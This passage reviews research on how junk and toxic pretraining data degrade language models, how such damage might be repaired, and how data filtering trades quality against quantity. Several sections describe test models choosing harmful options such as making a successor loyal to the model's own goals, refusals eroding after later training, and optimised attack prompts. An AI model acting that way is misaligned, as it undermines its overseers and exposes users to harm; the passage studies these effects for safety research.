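The tweet results don't fit the theory well. If a dataset's influence depended only on its size, 1.2 million tokens could hardly have harmed Llama, and a repair with more tokens than the junk should have worked. The mismatch is probably because the proof assumes the model learns from all its data together. In practice, developers train on one dataset after another, and recent text has more influence than its size would suggest. The proof also covers how well a model predicts text, not how well it reasons.

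Elasticity also does not predict a return to the baseline that Xing and colleagues used. Their Llama had been through post-training before it was trained on tweets, and its refusals and some of its reasoning habits came from that post-training. Under elasticity, post-training has a weaker hold on a model than pretraining does. A damaged model that moved back towards its pretrained state would therefore regain general knowledge but not these behaviours. A developer would have to teach them again, probably with data designed for that purpose.

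### Stronger repairs and what they require

Developers have several stronger options than the repairs tried on the tweet-trained model. Two of them need a copy of the undamaged model.

| Repair | Undamaged model needed? | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Yes, as a teacher | Any suitable text, including text the teacher writes |
| Averaging weights | Yes, its exact weights | None |
| Replay | No | Original training data or a close substitute |
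| Reinforcement learning | No | Problems whose answers a program can check |

A developer who has a copy of the model from before the harmful update could go back to it, so distillation and averaging make sense mainly when the update also taught the model something worth keeping.

In distillation, the undamaged model acts as a teacher and the damaged one as a student. Both read the same text, and at each position both assign a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the student to reduce the difference between the two sets of probabilities, which researchers usually measure as

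KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p(teacher) × log [p(teacher) / p(student)]

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. This tells the student much more than ordinary training does. A normal example shows only which token came next, while the teacher also shows how likely every alternative was.

In *Recover-LoRA*, Das, Patwari and Sirasao (2025) tested distillation on four small models. They damaged the models by adding noise to some of the weights, to imitate a fault in saving the model, rather than by training on bad data. The undamaged model generated 90,000 to 120,000 samples of text, and the damaged model learned from the undamaged model's probabilities on them. To reduce the computation needed, they froze the damaged weights and trained only small added matrices, a method called LoRA.

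Das and colleagues report that distillation recovered only 5 to 17% of the lost score in three of the four models. The best case was AMD-OLMo 1B, whose average score had fallen from 38.9 to 34.5. Distillation raised it to 35.2, a recovery of 17%. Even that gain came almost entirely from BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, while the score on MMLU fell from 31.4 to 18.0. The fourth model, Gemma 2 2B, ended up slightly worse than before the repair, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on 3 million good examples recovered 28% of its loss. Distillation with all the weights free to change made all four models worse. The damage in this experiment was random noise in the weights, which is very different from the effect of training on tweets. Distillation might therefore work better on a junk-trained model, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it.

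Averaging weights is much simpler. The developer takes each parameter in the damaged model and moves it part of the way back to its original value:

repaired = original + (1 − λ) × (damaged − original)

Setting λ to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 restores the original model. Values in between shrink the whole update, including the parts the developer wanted. This resembles having trained with a lower learning rate, probably with a similar trade-off. Zheng and colleagues tried a related method on the biography model, subtracting a scaled part of the weight change caused by the later training. This raised accuracy on the old questions from 11.2% to 22.6%, while accuracy on the new ones stayed above 99%. They could reach 30.8% on the old questions only when accuracy on the new ones fell to 95.8%.

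Palit and colleagues' subtraction is more selective because it removes only the main direction of the change. It too lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on the new ones. This looks like the most promising option for a model trained on junk data if its original weights are available, because it needs no data and very little computing.

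Replay mixes some of the original training data into the new data. In the biography experiment, Zheng and colleagues replayed 20% of the old data and kept accuracy on the old questions at 76.9%, compared with 11.2% without replay. Replaying 50% raised this only to 80.6%. The best method they found that needed no old data, freezing the lower layers of the network, reached 44.2%. These methods prevent loss during the new training and do not repair it afterwards. The recovery to 96% in the same study is better evidence that replay can repair damage, because it came from training on old questions after the model had lost accuracy on them.

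The original training data is often hard to get, because many developers build on models that other companies trained. A model can write imitations of its own training data, but a damaged model does this poorly. When Zheng and colleagues had their damaged model write 24,000 questions and answers like the old ones, fewer than 20% were usable, and accuracy on the old questions reached only 18.9%. An undamaged copy would probably write better ones. Xing and colleagues came closest to replay when they trained the damaged Llama on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, a public collection of web text. This helped less than instruction tuning, but C4 is only a rough substitute for Llama's original data and contains no post-training examples.

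Reinforcement learning needs neither the old model nor the old data. If reasoning leads to correct answers more often than guessing does, the damaged model should gradually return to reasoning as training rewards its correct answers. This change doesn't require much information. Wang and colleagues made reasoning models broadly misaligned by rewarding bad answers, using only a single score for each answer. Rewarding good answers might restore a broad habit just as easily. It would be less useful for lost facts, because training can't reward an answer that the model never gives.

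Xing and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning, which seems well suited to the tweet-trained Llama because the model still answered many questions correctly and most of its failures contained no reasoning. A developer could give this model and the control model the same reinforcement learning and compare the results. If the tweet-trained model began to reason again and caught up with the control, most of its loss was probably a habit of skipping reasoning. If it reasoned at length and still gave more wrong answers, the damage would have to lie deeper, in what the model knows or how well it can use that knowledge.

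## Whether the effects of pretraining data survive full post-training

Developers post-train nearly every model they release, whatever the quality of its pretraining data. If post-training removed the effects of poor data, developers would not need a separate step to repair them.

The tweet study cannot show whether the effects of pretraining data survive full post-training, because Xing and colleagues measured the harm from updating a finished model and gave it very little instruction tuning afterwards. A model trained on the same tweets early in pretraining may then be trained on trillions of tokens of other text and millions of instruction examples.

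A proper test needs models that differ only in their pretraining data and then go through identical post-training. Researchers also have to test the models before post-training, because otherwise they can't say how much of the difference it removed:

share remaining = (difference between the models after post-training) / (difference before it)

A share of 0 means post-training erased the data's effect, and a share of 1 means it left the effect unchanged.

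Few researchers can afford to test whether the effects of pretraining data survive full post-training, because each version of the data needs its own pretraining run. In *Alignment Pretraining*, one model of modest size took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost an estimated $35,000. A cheaper option is to train one model partway, make copies, and continue training each copy on different text.

### Text about AI systems

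*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to a full test. It examines whether a model is more likely to behave badly if its pretraining data contains many accounts of AI systems behaving badly. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training, and varied only the text about AI.

One version used the unfiltered web text. For a filtered version, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI companies, technical AI terms or hostile machines, about 9% of the pretraining text, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. They also had language models write nearly 15 million new documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI did something harmful in about half of these and acted safely in the rest. Two other versions each combined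 the unfiltered web text with one of these two sets, which made up about 1% of the training data.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a safe option and a harmful one. In one question, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The new documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

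Every model then received the same post-training. It began with two passes through 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens), including roughly 150,000 safety examples. Preference training followed. The main text reports 270,000 preference pairs, but the appendix lists 150,000 in one place and 259,922 in another.

The researchers also made versions in which the new documents appeared only at the very end of pretraining, in an extra billion tokens of continual pretraining. Half of those tokens came from the new documents and half from repeated mid-training data. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option on the questions with matching documents. For the last column, the researchers told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

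| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Safe AI documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Safe AI documents at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Harmful AI documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Harmful AI documents at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

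Most of the benefit of the safe documents survived post-training. Including them throughout pretraining lowered the rate of harmful choices by 35.5 percentage points before post-training and by 21.7 points after it, so 61% of the difference remained. With other instructions to the model, the share that remained was higher, up to 81%. On questions without matching documents, 58% remained, so the models had not simply memorised answers.

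The harmful documents are a better guide to what poor data does. Surprisingly, models trained on these documents throughout pretraining made fewer harmful choices after post-training than the unfiltered model did. The researchers suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to target in post-training, as *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* also argued about toxic text. That may be the reason, but the rate of harmful choices in one of these models had also dropped sharply at the start of mid-training, when the share of harmful documents in its data had not changed. The researchers could not explain that drop.

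When the harmful documents came at the end, their effect partly persisted. They raised the rate by 28.8 points before post-training and by 10.8 points after it. Between 23% and 38% of the difference remained, depending on the instruction to the model. Post-training thus removed most of a harmful influence but much less of a helpful one, as one would expect, since it pushes models towards good behaviour.

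### How this compares with the repairs on the tweet-trained model

The instruction tuning in *Alignment Pretraining* used roughly 700 times as many tokens as the largest repair that Xing and colleagues tried. The two repairs were much closer in size relative to the harmful text, with 4.8 times as many tokens in the tweet study and about 8 times as many for the model trained on harmful AI documents at the end of pretraining. Part of the harm therefore survived a repair that was large in both absolute and relative terms.

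This result makes it more plausible that some of the damage from junk tweets would also survive ordinary post-training, but it doesn't show that the damage would survive. There are also several reasons to be careful with the result.

The safety examples used in post-training dealt mainly with users who ask for dangerous or toxic content, whereas the test questions dealt with AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The researchers think this mismatch is why the model with safe documents made harmful choices slightly more often after post-training. Examples about deception and power-seeking might have removed more of the difference. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning. They trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

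The effect also depended on how closely the documents resembled the test. Adding fiction with kind and reliable AI characters worked much less well than adding documents about the specific situations in the questions. A model could also score low without special documents. The finished Olmo 3 7B, which had far more pretraining data and a fuller version of the same post-training, chose the harmful option 15.2% of the time, about as often as the models with safe documents.

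Post-training erased most of the differences between the models' scores for psychopathy and related traits on a personality questionnaire. Xing and colleagues found that training on junk tweets greatly raised Llama's psychopathy score, but this may be one of the easier effects to undo.

After post-training, the researchers trained the models on another 729 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models' rate of harmful choices stayed roughly the same, and they did not drift back towards their pretrained state. This is evidence against a strong form of elasticity, at least for this kind of further training. But safe documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four main models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

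### Teaching preferences from the start

In an earlier paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared shaping a model's behaviour during pretraining with the usual practice of letting it imitate all its training data and correcting it later. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to reduce toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code in the models' output.

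Their best method kept the bad text but labelled it. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both the text and the markers. To get good output, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker. This cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

For comparison, they trained models normally on half or nine tenths of the data and used the markers only for the rest. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the second half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. On toxicity and personal information, the models with markers throughout were also much more resistant to prompts that another model wrote to provoke bad output.

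These results do not show whether the models with markers throughout did better because they saw the markers earlier or because they saw more labelled text. They saw two to ten times as much of it as the other models, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour is closely tied to how much feedback it receives. Still, models given markers for only a tenth of the training budget did not catch up, even though that is much more training than developers normally use for post-training.

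The planted behaviour that Xing and colleagues cite, from work in 2024, is another effect of pretraining data that outlasted post-training.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up in *Safety Pretraining*, to 1.7-billion-parameter models and about 600 billion tokens. They had a language model rewrite harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turn the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and write educational texts about why certain actions are wrong. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful text to teach the models they were training to predict the tag when harmful text was coming.

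They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. Before instruction tuning, a model trained on ordinary web data complied 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained model 11%. Both then received instruction tuning that included refusals, and both rates fell to nearly zero. Testing the models at that point would have shown no benefit from the safety data. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After this, the ordinary model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the best safety-pretrained model with 8.4%.

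Only part of the reduction to 8.4% came from the data. It also depended on a search during text generation that discards continuations likely to lead to the warning tag. Instruction tuning differed slightly too, because models with the tag were also trained on some tagged examples. With only the rewritten pages, refusals and educational texts, the figure was 20.0%, still about half that of the ordinary model.

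Maini and colleagues argue that "alignment is not unlearning", meaning that post-training suppresses harmful behaviour a model picked up in pretraining, but the behaviour can come back. However, a model they trained on only the safest web pages did worse than the ordinary one, at 43.8%, and its refusals also wore off, despite much less exposure to harmful text. The return of old harmful behaviour therefore can't be the whole problem. For its refusals to last, a model may also need to learn in pretraining what harmful requests look like.

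In a later paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the same group (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) introduced this material at the start of pretraining, after 20%, after 60%, or not at all. The best starting point differed between tests. With ordinary text generation, models that began with safe text and received the material partway through were often the safest. With the search that uses warning tags, introducing it from the start worked best. Before instruction tuning, the model trained only on safe text was again the least safe.

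### Models that look alike until the next stage

The GSM8K result suggests that a test taken right after instruction tuning can miss an effect of pretraining data. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested that possibility in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They started with six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier amount, from a different source. The sources were ordinary web text, web text with a different quality filter, mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI systems ought to behave, and safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts.

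All six copies then received the same 100,000 instruction examples, including some refusals. Afterwards, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%. Their scores for instruction following and general ability were also within about a point of each other. Their refusal rates were similar because both copies learned to refuse from the same instruction examples. A statistical test across all six copies suggests that they were not perfectly matched, but the safety copy had no advantage at this stage that could explain the later results.

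The researchers continued with preference training on 60,000 pairs chosen for general helpfulness. All the copies then refused less often, because nothing in this training rewarded refusing. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The gap was largest on XSTest, a set of short unsafe prompts, where the rates fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points.

Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. The researchers rewarded the web and safety copies for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both rose from near zero to about 59% accuracy. During this training, the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points, while the safety copy's fell by only 6.1.

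The order of the training text strongly affected how much refusal behavior survived preference training. Lu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. During preference training, the refusal rate on XSTest fell by 34.8 points for the copy trained on the safety text last and by 50.7 points for the copy trained on it first. The second drop was about as large as that of a copy trained only on web text, so another 500 million tokens of web pages were enough to remove the benefit.

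The protection also faded as the model's earlier training grew longer. It was 9.1 points when the researchers added the safety text after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0 figure is very uncertain because results varied a lot between repeated runs. A commercial model trained on many trillions of tokens would presumably need much more than 500 million tokens of safety text for a similar effect. Yet in *Alignment Pretraining*, 500 million tokens at the end of a 550-billion-token run had a large effect that partly survived post-training. Those documents described almost the same situations as the test questions, so the effect probably depends on how closely the text matches the tested behaviour as well as on the amount of text.

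The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference between the two copies in how harmful their answers were. The safety text therefore seems to have preserved mainly a general tendency to refuse, rather than an ability to recognise danger. The researchers do not know how it did so. Preference training changed the parameters of both copies by almost exactly the same amount, so the safety copy was not simply harder to change.

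Even if a model repaired after junk training matches a control model after instruction tuning, it could still lose its refusals faster at the next update. To check for this, a developer would have to give both models another round of ordinary training and test them again. Xing and colleagues did not do this.

### Whether reasoning follows the same pattern

All of this evidence is about how models tend to behave, mostly whether they refuse harmful requests or choose a harmful option. In the tweet study, some of the largest losses were in reasoning and the use of long documents. These abilities may be harder to restore than refusals, because they depend on facts and methods that a few thousand examples can't teach. But modern post-training devotes far more effort to reasoning than to refusals, so it might repair reasoning better.

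*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) tests the role of pretraining more directly, using 8-billion-parameter models pretrained from scratch on a trillion tokens, with worked reasoning examples of varying quality and quantity added at different stages of training. Lu and colleagues cite it as evidence that reasoning data in pretraining changes what post-training can achieve. If so, a developer who left such data out could not fully make up for it later. But a lack of good examples is a different problem from the presence of junk, and a model could suffer from only one of them.

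*Alignment Pretraining* offers some indirect evidence that the effects of pretraining data survive post-training. About half of its instruction conversations, roughly a million, were mathematics, code or logic problems. After instruction training, the unfiltered model solved 35% of the GSM8K problems, while the finished Olmo 3 7B solved 86%. The reasoning examples evidently did not make up for the differences between the two models, but those differences were large. Olmo 3 had about 11 times as much pretraining and mid-training text, with more mathematics late in training, and it also went through reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the 51-point gap came from the quality of the pretraining data.

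The models in that study that differed only in their text about AI showed no clear pattern in reasoning scores after post-training. Adding safe AI documents throughout pretraining lowered the score on the easier ARC science questions from 85% to 74%. Adding the same documents to the filtered data left that score at 84% but lowered GSM8K to 24%. If the documents affected reasoning, the effect should have appeared in both cases and on the same tests. Chance differences between single training runs are a likelier explanation, and an effect of junk data would have to be larger than such differences before one run could reveal it.

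Other results suggest that reasoning is less sensitive to this sort of change. The four models that Sam and colleagues trained all scored between 41.8% and 43.5% on ARC-Challenge, although they had seen very different amounts of rewritten harmful text. The web and safety copies that Lu and colleagues trained learned arithmetic equally well from reinforcement learning, and both reached about 40% on a second task, combining given numbers to reach a target. Even 500 million tokens of mathematics or educational text at the end of pretraining made little difference to general ability after instruction tuning. That last result is weak evidence, however, because the web and safety copies did no better than guessing on MMLU and so had little general ability that better or worse data could change.

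Stronger models have gained much more from good data late in pretraining, as the recovery of Instella-MoE's mathematics score showed. This suggests that early training does not permanently determine how well a model reasons. Mid-training on high-quality data may therefore repair some of the harm from poor web text before post-training begins.

The tweet study may show something close to a worst case, because the junk came almost last in training. In the order experiment on refusals, text in that position had by far the most influence, and the same text lost its effect when more web pages followed it. If the same is true of junk tweets, a model trained on them early in pretraining would lose much less reasoning ability than one trained on them in its latest update.

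A direct test would mix junk tweets into pretraining at several concentrations and at different times, give every model the same post-training, including reinforcement learning, and compare their reasoning with that of a model trained without the tweets. None of these experiments did that. Copying a partly trained model, as Lu and colleagues did, would make the test less expensive, but the starting model would have to reason well enough already for a decline to be detectable.

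## What is lost when low-quality data is removed

Strict filtering may protect a model from poor data whose effects outlast post-training, but it also discards text that would have helped the model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives the example of DCLM-Baseline, an English dataset that keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DCLM-Baseline contains 3.8 trillion tokens, while Olmo 3 7B used 5.93 trillion in pretraining. A developer who trained a similar model on DCLM-Baseline alone would have to repeat much of it.

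### Why seeing toxic text can help

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* makes the best experimental case for keeping text that developers usually remove. In its account, a model represents each concept as a direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons, and it has far more concepts than independent directions, so some concepts have to overlap. If the training data contains little toxic text, the model's direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with those of common, harmless concepts. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then disturb those concepts too.

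The researchers call this overlap entanglement:

entanglement of a concept = largest |cosine similarity| between its direction and that of any other concept

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is independent of all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In the first experiment, a toy network had to fit 12 concepts into four dimensions. When one group of concepts was rare in the training data, those concepts were more entangled than the rest. With more examples, their entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8.

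They then trained several 1-billion-parameter models on the same filtered web text from C4, about 20 billion tokens, and varied the share of 4chan posts added to it from 0% to 25% of the data in steps of 5%. To see how distinctly each model represented toxicity, they trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a small component that moves information between words. The classifiers' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan data than with none, but more heads had highly accurate classifiers, and the correction method relies on the heads with the most accurate ones.

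That method, called steering, shifts the activity of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table compares a model trained only on C4 with one whose training data was 10% 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means steering has damaged its general ability.

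| Training data and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering made it less than half as toxic as the clean model on ToxiGen, with almost no loss of general ability. The advantage is smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where the clean model with strong steering and the 4chan model with medium steering had similar toxicity and similar prediction loss. The lowest toxicity scores also came with much higher prediction loss. A loss of 3.23 corresponds to choosing among about 25 equally likely tokens, compared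 with about 14 for the same model without steering.

The benefit extended to preference training, after which toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the one trained with 10% 4chan data. After instruction tuning, the scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6. The researchers also attacked the models with prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. Without it, they succeeded about 80% of the time against both.

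Adding 4chan data reduced toxicity only up to a point. Toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose beyond that, although it stayed below the clean model's level. After preference training, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% and rose again at 20%. General ability changed little. The clean model averaged 52% on eight other tests, and the model trained with 25% 4chan data averaged 51%. The researchers warn that the best proportion for a larger model may differ from 10%.

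These results show that removing all toxic text can make a model harder to correct, but keeping some helps only while the correction stays in place. Anyone who can run the model without steering gets a more toxic model than if the developer had filtered the data. The finding also does not easily extend to junk tweets. A model can recognise toxicity in text and avoid it, but the tweet-trained Llama's main fault was answering without reasoning. Nobody has shown that training on more superficial text makes this habit easier to correct.

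Toxic text may also be useful in other ways. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* cites a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects.

### How filters misjudge text

Developers who want to remove only bad text still have to rely on filters that make mistakes. Mohri and colleagues ran several standard filters on a random sample of Common Crawl and measured how much they kept.

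| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Limited repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

Much of the text these filters discard is of decent quality. The English filter removes good writing in every other language, and the common-word filter could reject a useful parts list as well as gibberish.

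The quality classifier also favours a narrow range of writing. Its examples of good text were model-written answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, so a page scores well if it resembles a chatbot's reply or a friendly explanation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that no ranking of documents is neutral, because whether a proof is better than a poem depends on what the model is for. The researchers instead ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, and needed less than half as much computing to match DCLM-Baseline on standard benchmarks. But models trained on pages chosen to match those benchmarks lost some of their broader abilities, so a filter can look better than it is if developers judge it by the same tests that guided its design.

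Some of these errors affect particular groups. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that the banned-word list used to filter C4 disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that a replica of GPT-3's quality filter gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

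The 4chan experiment hints at how such errors can arise. The 50 tokens closest to each model's toxic direction included "Gay" and "rapper" for the model trained only on C4, and "Jew" and "Jews" for the model also trained on 4chan posts. A toxicity filter with similar associations could reject harmless text that merely mentions these groups.

Language models that rate text have their own biases. GPT-4o-mini tended to rate longer tweets higher, and Xing and colleagues note that language models also give longer answers higher ratings when judging other models' output. The tweets GPT-4o-mini rated as high-quality included a lot of long, negative political commentary. A developer who filtered by these ratings would lose some concise, informative tweets and keep some long, negative ones.

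Removing duplicates can also discard useful information. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that documents with many copies in DCLM-Baseline tended to be better than average. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138-billion-token samples. A model trained on a random sample scored 42.2% on MMLU, compared with 28.5% when they removed all duplicates before sampling. The best result, 46.0%, came from keeping one copy of each document and using the number of copies it had as one of two signs of its quality.

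### Why the best filter depends on the training budget

A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer with a large training budget has to repeat it. The model learns less with each repetition, and eventually it would learn more from new, mediocre text than from another pass over excellent text.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) puts this into a formula, using models that learn to match images with captions. Leaving out repetition for the moment, the model's error after n examples is

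error = a × n^(−b) + d

where a and d are constants and b measures how useful the data is. At any given point in training, the reduction in error from the next example is proportional to b. The researchers assume that b shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the model sees the same data:

usefulness on pass k = b × (1/2)^((k − 1)/τ)

Here τ is the half-life, the number of further passes after which the data is half as useful as it was at first.

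The researchers ranked image-caption pairs by quality and estimated b, the usefulness of a pair the first time the model sees it. It was 0.18 for the best 10% of pairs and 0.10 for mediocre pairs, those ranked between the top 30% and the top 40%. Suppose, for illustration, that the usefulness of the best pairs halves every four passes. Over the first five passes it would be about 0.18, 0.15, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.09. One of the best pairs would start out 1.8 times as useful as a mediocre one, but by the fifth pass it would be less useful than a mediocre pair the model had never seen. This assumed half-life fits the paper's finding that the best pairs became less useful than the mediocre ones after the fourth pass.

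The best filter therefore depends on how long the model is trained. The full pool contained 128 million image-caption pairs, so the top 10% was 12.8 million. The researchers estimated that keeping the top 10% was best for training runs of up to 100 million examples, or about eight passes. The top 20% was best from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. In a run of 640 million examples, a model would go through the top 10% 50 times but the top 30% only about 17 times. These exact numbers may not hold for language models, because image-caption models learn by comparing examples with one another and can benefit more from repetition.

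Fang and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which repetition began to lose much of its value after about four passes. They found that a better training method can raise this limit. They compared models trained for ten passes on DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered dataset, with models trained for one pass on the RefinedWeb data it came from, which is ten times larger. The models trained on DCLM-Baseline scored higher, but only after the researchers increased weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorisation. In their largest model, doubling the weight decay raised the average score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523, whereas one pass over the same amount of fresh, strictly filtered text gave 0.550.

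Repetition is harder to avoid in languages with less text online. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) examines this for German, which has much less text than English even before filtering.

Researchers disagree about how quickly developers should loosen their filters as training runs get larger. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that the best share of web text to keep rises from 3% for a training run of 10^20 calculations to 30% for one of 10^23. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend after allowing for random variation between runs, and suggests that the first paper's result depends on extrapolation.

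Mohri and colleagues asked whether developers need to filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied each of the five filters in the table above, and trained models of different sizes for many passes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than without one throughout training. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually made the best predictions when trained on the unfiltered text.

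They also added deliberately useless text. Strings of random letters hurt small models, but the harm shrank as the models grew. Web pages with their words in random order even helped the 330-million-parameter model after enough training, perhaps because a shuffled page about France still shows that "France" and "Paris" belong together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough network can process good and bad text in separate parts. They prove a version of this for a very simple linear network that has to learn several tasks:

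lowest possible error = random noise + (the parts of the tasks that do not fit in the network)

If the network has enough room for every task, and the inputs reveal which task each example belongs to, the second term is zero and the useless tasks do no harm.

This result is not a reason for developers to stop filtering now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered Common Crawl would overtake RefinedWeb only at about 10^30 calculations, around 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 they give for the largest training runs. The result is also consistent with that of Fang and colleagues, who mainly studied different budgets and expect heavily repeated DCLM-Baseline to perform worse than less strictly filtered data once text is much scarcer than computing power.

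The result is also consistent with the harm from junk tweets, because Mohri and colleagues mixed their poor text with good text from the start. Training on tweets alone does little to teach a model to keep their style separate from everything else it does. They also measured mainly how well models predict educational and general web text, and did no post-training or safety tests. They do expect harm from text that looks trustworthy but teaches the wrong answer, such as many pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France. In a small check on four subjects, they found that pages supporting the correct answer to an exam question were more than ten times as common as pages contradicting it.

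### Rewriting poor text instead of discarding it

Some developers use a language model to improve poor text, so that they don't have to choose between a little good text and a lot of poor text. *Recycling the Web* (2025) starts from the idea that many web pages contain useful knowledge but present it badly. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B work out the purpose of each page, reason about how to achieve it, and write a better version. They kept only the best new versions, which they selected using a quality classifier trained with the same examples of good text as DCLM-Baseline's.

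A rewriting model can also introduce errors or drop facts. *RePro* (2025) addresses this by training the rewriting model with reinforcement learning to stay faithful to the original. It then scores the original and rewritten pages on the same quality measure and combines the best of both into one training set.

Rewriting can save facts that a filter would discard, but it does not remove the filter's bias. If the classifier gives higher scores to text that sounds like a chatbot, rewriting converts more of the web to that style. The model may then learn a page's content but not its author's dialect or style.

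Rewriting low-quality text with a language model also takes a lot of computation. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two calculations per parameter to write a token and about six to train on one. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 140 billion calculations to write a token, while a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 42 billion to train on it. The extra computation is easier to justify if developers use the rewritten text to train many models.

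Rewriting would probably help less with tweets than with web pages. A model can reorganise a long, rambling page, but a 30-token tweet contains little to reorganise. Most of the content in a longer version would have to come from the rewriting model.

### What a filter for junk tweets would remove

In the tweet study, engagement junk means tweets that are both short and very popular. Filtering by length alone would remove a very different amount of text than filtering by popularity alone. Xing and colleagues measured how common each property is in their collection. They also trained Llama 3 8B on tweets chosen by only one property and compared it with a control trained on tweets at the opposite extreme of that property. The last three columns show how many points worse the junk-trained model did than its control on ARC-Challenge with step-by-step reasoning, RULER and AdvBench.

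| Tweets | Share of posts | Share of tokens | Reasoning | Long documents | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 interactions | 2.84% | 2.86% | 16.6 | 13.7 | 6.4 |
| 30 tokens or fewer | 51.09% | 27.48% | 10.0 | 16.9 | 28.6 |
| Both | about 1.5% (estimate) | about 0.8% (estimate) | 14.9 | 18.7 | 20.8 |

Xing and colleagues do not report the share of tweets that meet both criteria. The estimates in the last row assume that length and popularity are unrelated, which is roughly right because the two were only weakly correlated in the study. Whatever the correlation, the share of tweets meeting both criteria cannot exceed 2.84%.

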